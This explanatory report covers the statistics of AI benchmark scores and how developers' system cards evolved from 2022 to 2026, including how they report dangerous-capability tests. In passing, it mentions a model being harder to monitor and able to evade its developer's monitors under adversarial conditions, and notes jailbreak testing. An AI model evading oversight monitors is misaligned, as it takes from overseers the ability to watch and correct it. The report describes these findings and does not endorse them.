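A developer can also occupy more of the frontier by offering more effort settings, because each setting is plotted as its own point. Artificial Analysis found several settings of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on the cost frontier of its coding index. Yet Astra scored no higher on that index than its predecessor, and Sol scored three points lower than its own.

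Costs vary so widely that designers often plot them on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling covers the same distance. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at high effort, $14.19 at xhigh and $44.70 at max. The step from xhigh to max is about four times as long as the step from high to xhigh on an ordinary axis, but only about one and a half times as long on a logarithmic one. A reader who overlooks the scale will therefore underestimate how expensive the max setting is.

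### 98% or 97.6%

OpenAI's Astra announcement opens by saying that the model "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score". The table further down the page gives 97.6%, as does The Next Web's report. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that this version of the test has 43 problems and that scores normally exclude the two public ones. Each of the remaining 41 problems is therefore worth about 2.4 percentage points, and 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers. The rounding is harmless here because the nearest other possible scores are 95.1% and 100%, but "40 out of 41" would have been more informative than 98% or 97.6%.

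The decimals in the table look more precise than they are. It lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0%, but 34 correct answers out of 41 would be 82.9%. Someone may have rounded the score to 83% and then added a zero, or the figure may be an average over several runs.

Rounding matters more when scores are compared. Scores of 74.4% and 74.5% round to 74% and 75%, which turns a gap of 0.1 points into a gap of 1 point. The 13 points in The Decoder's headline *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* come from scores of 88% and "about 75 percent". A 13-point lead is impossible on a single run of 41 problems, because a lead of five problems is 12.2 points and a lead of six is 14.6.

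### The standard error of a score

Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool, and the standard error measures how far such estimates typically miss. If a model gets a share p of n independent tasks right, and each task is simply right or wrong, then

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

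The range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it is the 95% confidence interval. For the gap between two models, A and B, whose errors are independent,

SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

Suppose A solves 80% of 500 tasks and B solves 82%.

1. The standard error for A is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points.
2. The standard error for B is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 500), or 1.7 points.
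3. The standard error of the gap is √(1.8² + 1.7²), or about 2.5 points.

B's lead of 2 points is smaller than its standard error, and the 95% interval runs from a 2.9-point lead for A to a 6.9-point lead for B. Two equally good models would differ by at least 2 points in about 42% of such tests. To be significant by this method, B's lead would have to be about 4.9 points, or stay at 2 points on a benchmark of about 3,000 tasks.

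GPT-5's lead over Claude Opus 4.1 on SWE-bench Verified was far weaker than B's. The gap was 0.4 points with a standard error of about 2.8, even before accounting for the 23 tasks that OpenAI left out. Anthropic's 0.1-point correction of an MMMU-Pro score was also small relative to the standard error. By the same formula, a test with a score of about 70% would need about 210,000 questions to have a standard error of 0.1 points.

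The formula is unreliable for very small tests. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives GPT-5.4 Pro's results on 48 problems, 28 of which OpenAI had access to. The model solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back, the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see. By the formula, the gap is about 2.2 standard errors, just enough to be significant. But Epoch AI reported no significant difference, and Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better, supports that conclusion, since chance alone would produce a split at least as unlikely about 7% of the time.

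The simple formula can also understate uncertainty when questions are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong at once. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. SWE-bench Verified draws its 500 tasks from only 12 software projects, so the formula probably understates the uncertainty there too.

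### Comparing models task by task

The calculation for A and B ignored the fact that they took the same test. If the 500 tasks happened to be easy ones, both scores would go up, and that piece of luck would cancel out in the gap between them. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at the difference on each task. Tasks that both models solve, or both fail, contribute nothing to the gap. If only B solves b of the n tasks and only A solves c of them, then

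SE of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

All four rows below describe 500 tasks on which A scores 80% and B scores 82%:

| Solved only by B | Solved only by A | SE of the gap | Lead ÷ SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 72 | 2.5 points | 0.8 |
| 45 | 35 | 1.8 points | 1.1 |
| 20 | 10 | 1.1 points | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.6 points | 3.2 |

The top row shows the result expected if the two models' successes were independent. In practice, models tend to fail the same tasks, so real comparisons usually belong further down the table. In the bottom row, B solves every task that A solves and ten more, which makes the same 2-point lead strong evidence that B is better.

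Miller gives an equivalent formula for readers who know the correlation r between the two models' results:

SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

A correlation of 0.5, close to the one in the second row, reduces the standard error from 2.5 points to about 1.8. In an example, Miller says that a correlation of 0.5 cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, but the formula gives a half.

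Even a paired comparison can leave a headline lead statistically insignificant. If GPT-5.5 solved 31 of the 41 FrontierMath problems, Fable 5's lead was five. The best case for Anthropic is that Fable 5 solved everything GPT-5.5 did and five more. If the two models were equally good, each problem that only one of them solved would be equally likely to go to either, and the chance that all five went to the same model would be 2 × 0.5^5, or about 6%, which just misses the usual 5% threshold. Astra led Fable 5.1 by four problems, for which the best case is 12.5%. This uncertainty matters much more than whether OpenAI reports 98% or 97.6%.

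Readers cannot make a paired comparison from a launch table, because the comparison requires each model's result on every task. Miller therefore asks developers to publish the paired differences with their standard errors and correlations. Without these, the cautious choice is to use the formula for independent scores, since a lead that is statistically significant under that formula will normally be significant in a paired test too.

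### What repeated runs add

A model may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a coding agent's score could vary by several points from one run to another. The standard error of a single-run score already includes this variation, as well as the variation from the choice of benchmark tasks. Averaging several runs reduces only the variation between runs.

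Miller calculates how much repeated runs help on a test whose questions range evenly from those a model never gets right to those it always does. Compared with a single run, two runs per question reduce the variance of the average score by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. For the same reason, an evaluator who runs 500 tasks five times can't treat the results as 2,500 independent tasks.

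Some readers care only about the tasks in the benchmark, perhaps because those tasks resemble their own work. For them, the choice of tasks is not a source of error, but random variation between runs still is. Suppose models A and B each have 60 tasks out of 500 that they solve half the time, and each model's results on the other 440 never change. The standard error is then √(60 × 0.25) / 500, or about 0.8 points, for one run of either model, and about 1.1 points for the gap between single runs. With five runs of each model, the standard error of the gap between their averages falls to about 0.5 points. A 2-point lead for B would then show fairly clearly that B is better at these 500 tasks, but not whether it is better at others.

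An evaluator could also make the answers more consistent by setting the temperature to zero, but Miller advises against this. In an example with true-or-false questions, setting it to zero removes the random variation between runs but triples the variance between questions, because the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. The total variance is the same as for a single ordinary run, and the evaluator can no longer reduce it by repeating the test.

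### Who prints intervals

Confidence intervals were uncommon when Miller wrote in 2024. Chatbot Arena, the voting site later called LMArena, had made them familiar for its ratings, and Meta's technical report on Llama 3 included them for a number of benchmarks. Four documents from 2026 show that practice still varies, even within one company:

| Document | Publisher | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra announcement | OpenAI, the developer | None in the 40 rows of results |
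| OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) | The developer | 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's refusals |
| Article on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Artificial Analysis, an outside tester | None in the text |
| Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) | The benchmark's owner | On all five scores in its coding comparison |

Two of the four documents include intervals, but the only launch announcement doesn't. The sample is too small to show how common intervals are across the industry. Neither document without intervals gives the number of runs behind its main scores, although Artificial Analysis lists its repeats on a separate methods page.

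OpenAI evidently knows how to calculate intervals, so it chose to leave them out of the announcement. Its system card also reports statistical significance unevenly. For tests with images, OpenAI reports that Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol and that its one decline, on hateful content, "is not statistically significant". It does not say there whether the improvements were significant.

Mercor's results show that margins of error take little space to report. On its software engineering benchmark, Fable 5 scored 65.5% ± 6.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% ± 6.3%. If these are 95% intervals, Fable 5's 20.2-point lead is more than four times its standard error of about 4.5 points. Three other models scored between 40.8% and 41.5%, each with a margin of more than 6 points, so their order is almost no evidence of which is best.

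Readers can also be too strict with such margins if they dismiss every gap where the intervals overlap. Two intervals of ± 6.3 points overlap whenever the scores are less than 12.6 points apart, but a gap of about 8.9 points (6.3 × √2) is significant, and a smaller gap often is in a paired comparison.

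## How the system card grew from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's first system card, in 2022, was a single web page. In April 2026, Anthropic published one of 244 pages. Over those four years, developers added new kinds of tests and began using the card to explain why they considered a model safe enough to release.

### From web pages to long reports

Meta published a system card in February 2022 for the software that orders posts in the Instagram feed. Its researchers argued that a model card covers one model, while a product such as a feed combines several models with other software, so readers need an account of the whole system. The Instagram card explained to ordinary users how the app gathers posts, predicts what a person will find interesting and orders the posts, but it included no benchmark results.

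In April 2022, OpenAI took up the idea for DALL·E 2, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Its card described the restrictions on who could use the program, the filters on requests and images, and the problems that outside experts had found when they tried to misuse it. Most of the evidence consisted of examples. OpenAI's cards still cover the model, the safeguards around it and the findings of testers.

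The GPT-4 system card of March 2023 had 60 pages, and OpenAI attached it to the model's technical report. One half listed the dangers OpenAI had looked for, from invented facts to help with making weapons, and the other described its preparations for release. More than 50 outside experts had taken part. OpenAI put answers from an early version of GPT-4 next to answers from the released one to show what the safety training had changed. The exam and benchmark scores were in the main part of the technical report, and OpenAI has mostly kept capability scores out of its system cards since.

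Anthropic at first reported safety and capability results in one document. Its model card for Claude 2, from July 2023, covered these results and the model's intended uses and limits in about 15 pages. The Claude 3 card, from March 2024, had 42 pages and put the capability scores before most of the safety results. It also reported tests under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rules adopted in 2023 that base a model's required safeguards on its dangerous abilities.

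In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with a joint system card of 120 pages, nearly three times the length of its card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months earlier. Much of the growth came from two new chapters, one on alignment and one on the possible welfare of Opus 4. General benchmark scores appeared in the launch announcement instead of the card. By November they were back in the card, in the second chapter of the roughly 150-page card for Claude Opus 4.5.

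| Published | Document | Length | General capability scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | DALL·E 2 system card | One web page | None |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 system card | 60 pages | In the technical report |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 model card | About 15 pages | In the card |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 model card | 42 pages | In the card, before most safety results |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 system card | 120 pages | In the launch announcement |
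| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 system card | About 150 pages | Chapter 2 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview system card | 244 pages | Chapter 6 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 system card | 194 pages | Chapter 8 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 system card | 212 pages | Chapter 8 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra system card | More than 70 pages | In the launch announcement |

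### Late and missing cards in 2025

While Anthropic's cards were getting longer, other developers released important models with no card, or published one weeks later. OpenAI had published GPT-4o's system card almost three months after releasing the model in May 2024, but three cases in 2025 drew much more criticism, partly because the companies had by then made public promises. Google and OpenAI had agreed with the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, and both had joined xAI and others in signing safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

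| Model | Release | First card or report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | No system card | – |
| Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 days |

Google told TechCrunch that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for safety but had not published a model card because the release was "experimental", and it promised a card for the general release. The excuse was weak because Google had opened the model to users of its free app within days. The card it published in April was six pages long. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the documentation "meager", and Google published a fuller report on April 28. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security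 Institute, had examined the model.

OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get its own card. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, responded that system cards were the industry's main tool for telling the public about safety testing. OpenAI had a better case than Google, because it had already documented the risks of its stronger reasoning models. But it was promoting GPT-4.1 for its large gains in coding, and it gave readers no document they could use to check whether those gains had brought new risks.

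A month later, OpenAI opened a website for safety results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, the company intended to update the site periodically, whereas system cards reported safety measures at launch. OpenAI also said the site would include only some of its results.

xAI released Grok 4 without safety documentation. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Both worked for competitors, but anyone could check that the documentation was missing. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders could not see the results until xAI published a short card six weeks after the launch.

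Some of this reporting is now required by law. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a report, including a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, when they release a new frontier model. The European Union's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, though they don't have to publish all of it.

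### The Claude Mythos Preview card

Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, its first for a model it had decided not to make generally available. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and Anthropic limited access to partners who would use it for defence.

The card had 244 pages at launch, according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026). Anthropic added a page of corrections the next day. The page numbers in that version give the length of each part:

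| Part of the card | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Title, corrections, abstract and contents | 9 | 4% |
| Introduction and release decision | 6 | 2% |
| Tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy | 31 | 13% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 3% |
| Alignment | 91 | 37% |
| Model welfare | 39 | 16% |
| Capabilities | 15 | 6% |
| Impressions | 20 | 8% |
| Appendix | 27 | 11% |

The alignment chapter is more than twice as long as the Claude 3 card. The cybersecurity chapter is short, even though cybersecurity concerns determined how Anthropic released the model, but Anthropic put many of the technical details in a separate blog post. It moved its tests of ordinary conversation, such as those on political bias and users' wellbeing, to the appendix because few people would have such conversations with this model.

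"Impressions" was a new chapter of conversations and anecdotes that staff had found striking or amusing. Anthropic argued that every model has a character that is hard to capture with formal tests. Regular users would probably agree, but staff picked the examples, so readers cannot tell how typical they are. The day after publication, Anthropic removed one quotation from the chapter because it came from another model, Claude Opus 4.6. The outlines of the later cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 do not include this chapter.

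This was also the first card under the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which moved the full argument about catastrophic risk into periodic Risk Reports. When a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, Anthropic must explain, in the system card or elsewhere, how the model affects the earlier analysis. A reader who wants the whole argument therefore needs at least two documents. For Mythos Preview there was a third, an update on the risk that the model might pursue aims of its own.

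Anthropic also described a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, which it completed before staff began using an early version widely on February 24, six weeks before the card came out. Developers publish system cards when they release or announce a model, so outsiders usually learn about internal use only afterwards.

### Cards from July to November 2026

Anthropic settled on a standard outline during 2026. Its cards for Opus 5 in July and for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September have the same nine chapters in the same order:

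1. Introduction
2. Tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy
3. Cybersecurity
4. Safeguards and harmful requests
5. Safety as an agent
6. Alignment
7. Model welfare
8. Capabilities
9. Appendix

A reader who knows either the Opus 5 or the Fable 5.1 card can quickly find the same subject in the other, but may not find the same test. The Opus 5 card has separate sections on "overconfidence" and "lazy investigation". The Fable 5.1 card, published six weeks later, has no sections with those names, but adds sections on "self-recognition bias" and "copying of answers". The Opus 5 card also has sections on the benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and BrowseComp, which are missing from the Fable 5.1 outline, while Terminal-Bench-Science appears only in the later card.

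Anthropic published the card for Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, three weeks after the one for Fable 5.1. Its executive summary covers each test area in turn and compares the model mainly with Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic refers readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for its conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. The main addition was broader alignment testing. Anthropic says in the launch announcement that it added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents.

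By contrast, OpenAI's September 3 card for GPT-6 Astra gives about 51 of its first 70 pages to alignment and monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing from its written reasoning). Tests of dangerous capabilities start on page 71, in the tenth chapter. Astra was the first model to reach "Critical", the top level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's policy. OpenAI says the framework required safeguards even for internal use. It describes these in a separate chapter, and they include encryption of the model's files and a period of restricted use.

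Eleven weeks later, OpenAI changed the order. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) puts the Preparedness Framework assessment directly after the opening overview and the notes on training and internal use. This suits readers who want to know first how dangerous the company considers the model. It also means that chapter numbers don't help in comparing the two cards.

### How four developers arrange their results

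By 2026 the four developers criticised or praised most often for their cards had adopted quite different arrangements:

| Developer | Safety documentation | General capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One long PDF for each release, plus periodic Risk Reports | In the launch table and a late chapter of the card |
| OpenAI | A set of web pages with a PDF copy and a change log | Mainly in the launch announcement |
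| Google | A short model card, with separate safety reports for its most capable models | In the model card and launch announcement |
| xAI | A short, late card for Grok 4 and a first extensive card for Grok 4.6 in August 2026 | For Grok 4, in the launch presentation |

Anthropic's PDF is the easiest to search, save and cite by page. The company also uses it for details about capability tests that would clutter an announcement. The Mythos Preview card has more than four pages on whether the model had seen test questions in training.

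OpenAI publishes its cards on a website called the Deployment Safety Hub. Each section of the GPT-6.2 card has its own web address, so readers can link directly to a particular test. General scores mostly appear outside the cards. OpenAI opens its Astra announcement with results on FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench, while the card's capability results mostly concern health and the dangerous abilities that OpenAI tracks. One exception is OpenAI's own version of Epoch AI's general capabilities index, which the GPT-6.2 card includes in its assessment of whether the model could speed up AI research.

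Both choices are defensible. OpenAI's division keeps the system card focused on safety. But thezvi makes a good case for Anthropic's approach. What a model can do affects how dangerous it is, so a safety document that leaves out capabilities omits part of the evidence. OpenAI's approach also puts the capability scores in a document written to sell the model.

OpenAI releases models so often that it documents many of them as additions to earlier cards. *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, says that the safety approach was largely the one described in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, so a reader had to consult all three documents. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is about a separate model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and has sections on most of the subjects that a full card covers.

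The documentation for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, is even harder to follow. OpenAI first described the model in an appendix to the Astra card on September 22, then published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7 and another addendum on October 29. Four of the eight recent documents listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page are addenda or updates.

Google's arrangement is the quickest to read and gives outsiders the least to check. thezvi complained that Google's overview for Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly mentioned tests without giving their results. Anthropic also left out results in several places in its 150-page card for Opus 4.5, so long cards can have gaps too.

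xAI improved most, from a low starting point. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6 as the first Grok model with any kind of extensive card, which means that xAI took more than a year after the criticism of Grok 4 to produce one.

### Corrections and change logs

Anthropic and OpenAI both list later changes at the front of a card. Many entries fix spelling or credit a contributor, but some change what a result means:

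| Card | Days after publication | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1 | Anthropic updated the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studied the model's welfare |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2 | It changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections, and the best effort level on one test from max to high |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6 | It replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" |
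| GPT-6 Astra | 19 | OpenAI revised HealthBench scores after finding a misconfigured test |

The Opus 4.8 correction involves no score, but it matters to anyone repeating the test because a larger token budget adds more than ten points on some benchmarks. A researcher who followed the card's first version and stopped the model at a million tokens could have got a lower score and wrongly suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. The wrong names on the Fable 5 figures could also have misled readers, since Fable and Mythos have different safeguards and sometimes different scores.

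Developers vary in how much they reveal about a correction. Anthropic printed the old and new figures even for a 0.1-point correction to the Opus 4.6 card. OpenAI wrote that it had revised Astra's HealthBench values but did not include the old ones in the log, so readers need a saved copy of the first version to see how large the error was.

In the same round of corrections, Anthropic changed how the Opus 4.6 card described a commitment the company had made with Opus 4.5. In the first version, the commitment covered "all future models" above a certain level of capability; in the corrected version, it covers "all future frontier models". Anthropic explained that the original commitment used the narrower wording. Without the change log, a critic comparing the two versions might have accused the company of quietly weakening its commitment.

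OpenAI made its most substantial changes to the Astra card six days after the launch. It explained which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and added that finding no failures in them does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. It also removed a chart that it thought might confuse people. These changes made the card more accurate, but many journalists and customers had probably already read the earlier version.

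An earlier copy of the Opus 4.6 card has its own web address and no change log, so someone who follows an old link to it gets no warning that Anthropic has since revised the scores. OpenAI avoids this problem when it edits its web pages in place, though PDFs downloaded earlier will still be out of date.

Readers also need to be careful when comparing scores across cards, because an older model's scores can change from one card to the next without any error. OpenAI notes in the Astra card that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. It adds that results in earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because it has changed its policies, graders and test questions. An apparent improvement between cards could therefore come partly from a change of grader.

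### How many words the cards contain

In September 2026, Campsie and colleagues, writing for the research group Free Systems, collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words. They report that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. The average across all 22 documents is only about 21,600 words because the model cards are much shorter.

The two figures limit how many of the 22 can be system cards. Sixteen system cards of average length would have 491,200 words, more than the whole collection, so there were at most 15. The rest of the total belongs to the model cards:

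| System cards | Model cards | Average length of a model card |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 | 2,200 words |
| 14 | 8 | 5,800 words |
| 12 | 10 | 10,800 words |

Anthropic's cards were the longest on average. OpenAI's longest was the Astra card, which Free Systems' *Model Cards*, the project's online index, lists at 28,000 words. If the group counted words the same way for this figure and for the average across system cards, even OpenAI's longest card was shorter than average, and Anthropic's cards must have raised that average.

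The collection shows how much the best-known developers publish, but it isn't a representative sample of the industry. The index has since grown to 28 models, 16 of them from OpenAI or Anthropic. Moonshot and DeepSeek have one each, although Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models.

### Whether longer cards help readers

An adult reading at 240 words a minute, a typical speed for ordinary prose, would need a little over two hours to read an average system card and about 33 hours to read the whole collection. Few people who buy or regulate these models have that much time, and much of the text is technical enough to slow them down.

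The best argument for long system cards is that outsiders can check a claim only if the developer has published the details. A specialist in biological weapons can read only the 31 pages on the Responsible Scaling Policy in the Mythos Preview card. Someone who doubts the score on Humanity's Last Exam can look for gaps in the list of websites Anthropic blocked during the test. These readers use the card as a reference book, and cutting it would remove evidence they need. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's shorter card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's "giant doorstops".

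Length also has drawbacks for the public. A developer can disclose a worrying result on page 130 and reasonably expect few people to see it. Routine results take up space too. Reviewing the GPT-6.2 card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that a card has to include many things in case something goes wrong, even though they look exactly as one would expect.

Developers have responded by writing summaries. OpenAI opens the Astra card with seven points, the fifth of which is that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions. OpenAI also published this overview as a separate web page that links to the full card. Developers deserve credit for including unfavourable findings in their summaries, but they still choose which ones to include.

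Outside writers offer a check on that choice. Mowshowitz published a review of the GPT-6.2 card four days after OpenAI released it, going section by section and skipping whatever looked as expected. The review also contains a good deal of judgement. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, while Mowshowitz thought it seemed "pretty misaligned". Readers benefit from a second opinion, but they need the card itself to decide between the two. Campsie and colleagues note that Mowshowitz's analyses are often as long as books, so some readers will need a shorter summary.

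News reports are shorter and more selective. Ars Technica headlined its report on the Mythos Preview card with the 20 hours of psychiatry Anthropic had given Claude. The psychiatrist's assessment, an unusual and entertaining part of the card, takes up no more than three of its 245 pages. The headline did not mention the 91 pages on alignment.

Free Systems went furthest and tried to fit the most useful findings about each model on a trading card. Its card for Astra lists OpenAI's headline ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9 with a short description of the test, but does not mention OpenAI's custom scaffold next to the score.

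## How system cards report safety tests

Developers hope for high scores in a capability table, but they usually want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A low score on these tests lets them release the model with fewer safeguards. A launch table only compares models on a test, while in a system card the developer uses test results to argue that a model cannot or will not do something dangerous in the outside world.

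### What a low score can rule out

The reasoning behind a reassuring low score usually has this form:

1. A model with the dangerous ability would score at least T on this test.
2. The new model scored below T.
3. Therefore the new model does not have the ability.

Readers can check the second step against the published results, but the first is much harder to verify. It is false if the tester used a weak prompt, allowed too few tokens or withheld useful tools, because even a capable model could then score below T. The same settings affect capability scores, but a developer has more reason to choose them well for a launch table than for a safety test, where a higher score could delay the release.

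Refusals can also make a model seem less capable than it is, so Anthropic runs some tests on "helpful-only" versions of its models. It found that a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5.5 was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 at running a simulated covert influence campaign.

A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because most tests cover only part of what an attacker would have to do. Answering questions about laboratory work, for example, is easier than doing it. A model that fails the easier part probably can't do the whole, but once models pass it, the test can no longer be used to rule out the danger. METR (2026) had this problem in June 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR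 could not set a limit. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on the trend across earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

Readers also need to know how people do on the same test. OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on the recommended version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to solve problems in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, which created the test, reported that expert virologists averaged about 22%. Without that comparison, o3's score would look mediocre in a launch table.

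The format of a test can also hide progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares two versions of the virology test. OpenAI's report on o3 used questions with a single correct choice, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio required the models to pick out every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so anyone who relied on OpenAI's report would have missed a 9-point improvement in a dangerous ability. SecureBio published this recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not ignored it.

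### The biological weapons judgement for Opus 5.5

Anthropic's policy distinguishes two levels of chemical and biological ability. CB-1 relates to making known weapons and CB-2 to making novel ones. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The reasoning in the card's summary comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, had weaknesses that kept it below CB-2.
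2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests.
3. Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of those weaknesses.
4. Such weaknesses limit how far a model can replace scarce human experts.
5. Therefore Opus 5.5 is below CB-2.

The first premise depends on another system card. If Anthropic was too lenient with Mythos 5.1, it repeated the mistake with Opus 5.5. Comparing each model with the last one can also miss gradual progress toward the threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams worked on scientific problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up 79% from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, which was released seven weeks earlier. If the teams had 16 hours, as some of their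 comments suggest, the estimated speed-up rose from about four times to seven and a half.

The second premise depends on the quality of the tests. Two models can get similar scores because they have similar abilities or because the test is too easy to show a difference, as happened with o1 and o3. The summary doesn't include the scores, so readers need the full chapter to see how much room the tests left for higher scores.

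The third premise is compatible with Opus 5.5 having improved on some of the weaknesses. The argument still holds if any one of them is enough to keep a model below CB-2, which is the more natural reading of Anthropic's word "disqualifying". If only the combination was disqualifying, a partial improvement could weaken the argument.

The fourth has the best support, although the summary leaves that support out. According to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, no report from these exercises had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The highest-rated report on Mythos 5.2 came from a team of experts on viruses that infect bacteria. Such a team could have corrected many of the model's errors, so the low feasibility scores are better evidence than a list of the model's weaknesses.

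The conclusion is therefore probably right. Mowshowitz agreed with the equivalent decision for Mythos 5.2 but also asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without an answer, readers can't tell whether a feasibility score of 3 is far below CB-2 or just under it. A mistake would have done less harm than it might seem, because Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1.

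Developers can also change their thresholds. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on updated thresholds for novel weapons and the automation of AI research. Two cards that both place a model below the threshold may therefore refer to different thresholds.

### Three reports and the STREAM criteria

STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. The 28 criteria in its first version cover the test's relevance to a real threat, how it was built and graded, how testers drew out the model's ability, the results, the comparison scores and how the results were interpreted. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so at most 23 apply to a single test.

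Reed and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. For most tests, two of the researchers judged each criterion separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them.

At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and at least one fully met eight. Individual tests did worse:

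| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. The most important omissions were example questions, full details of how the testers drew out the model's ability, and a statement of what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong. Readers need the last two to check the first step of the argument from a low score.

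Some of the other gaps would have been easy to fill. Google gave confidence intervals for the virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled intervals. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts to Google's chart, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The comparison was a little unfair to the experts, because they had taken the harder version of the virology test. Still, with the experts included, the chart gives the impression of performance around or above expert level, rather than steady progress from one Gemini model to the next.

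Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions required a model to recall facts or to plan. With only 33 questions, the standard error could be as large as √(0.25/33), or 8.7 percentage points, so a score would have to be about 17 points below a threshold to be clearly under it. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example from a private test, with sensitive parts removed if necessary, which would explain the test without revealing the other questions.

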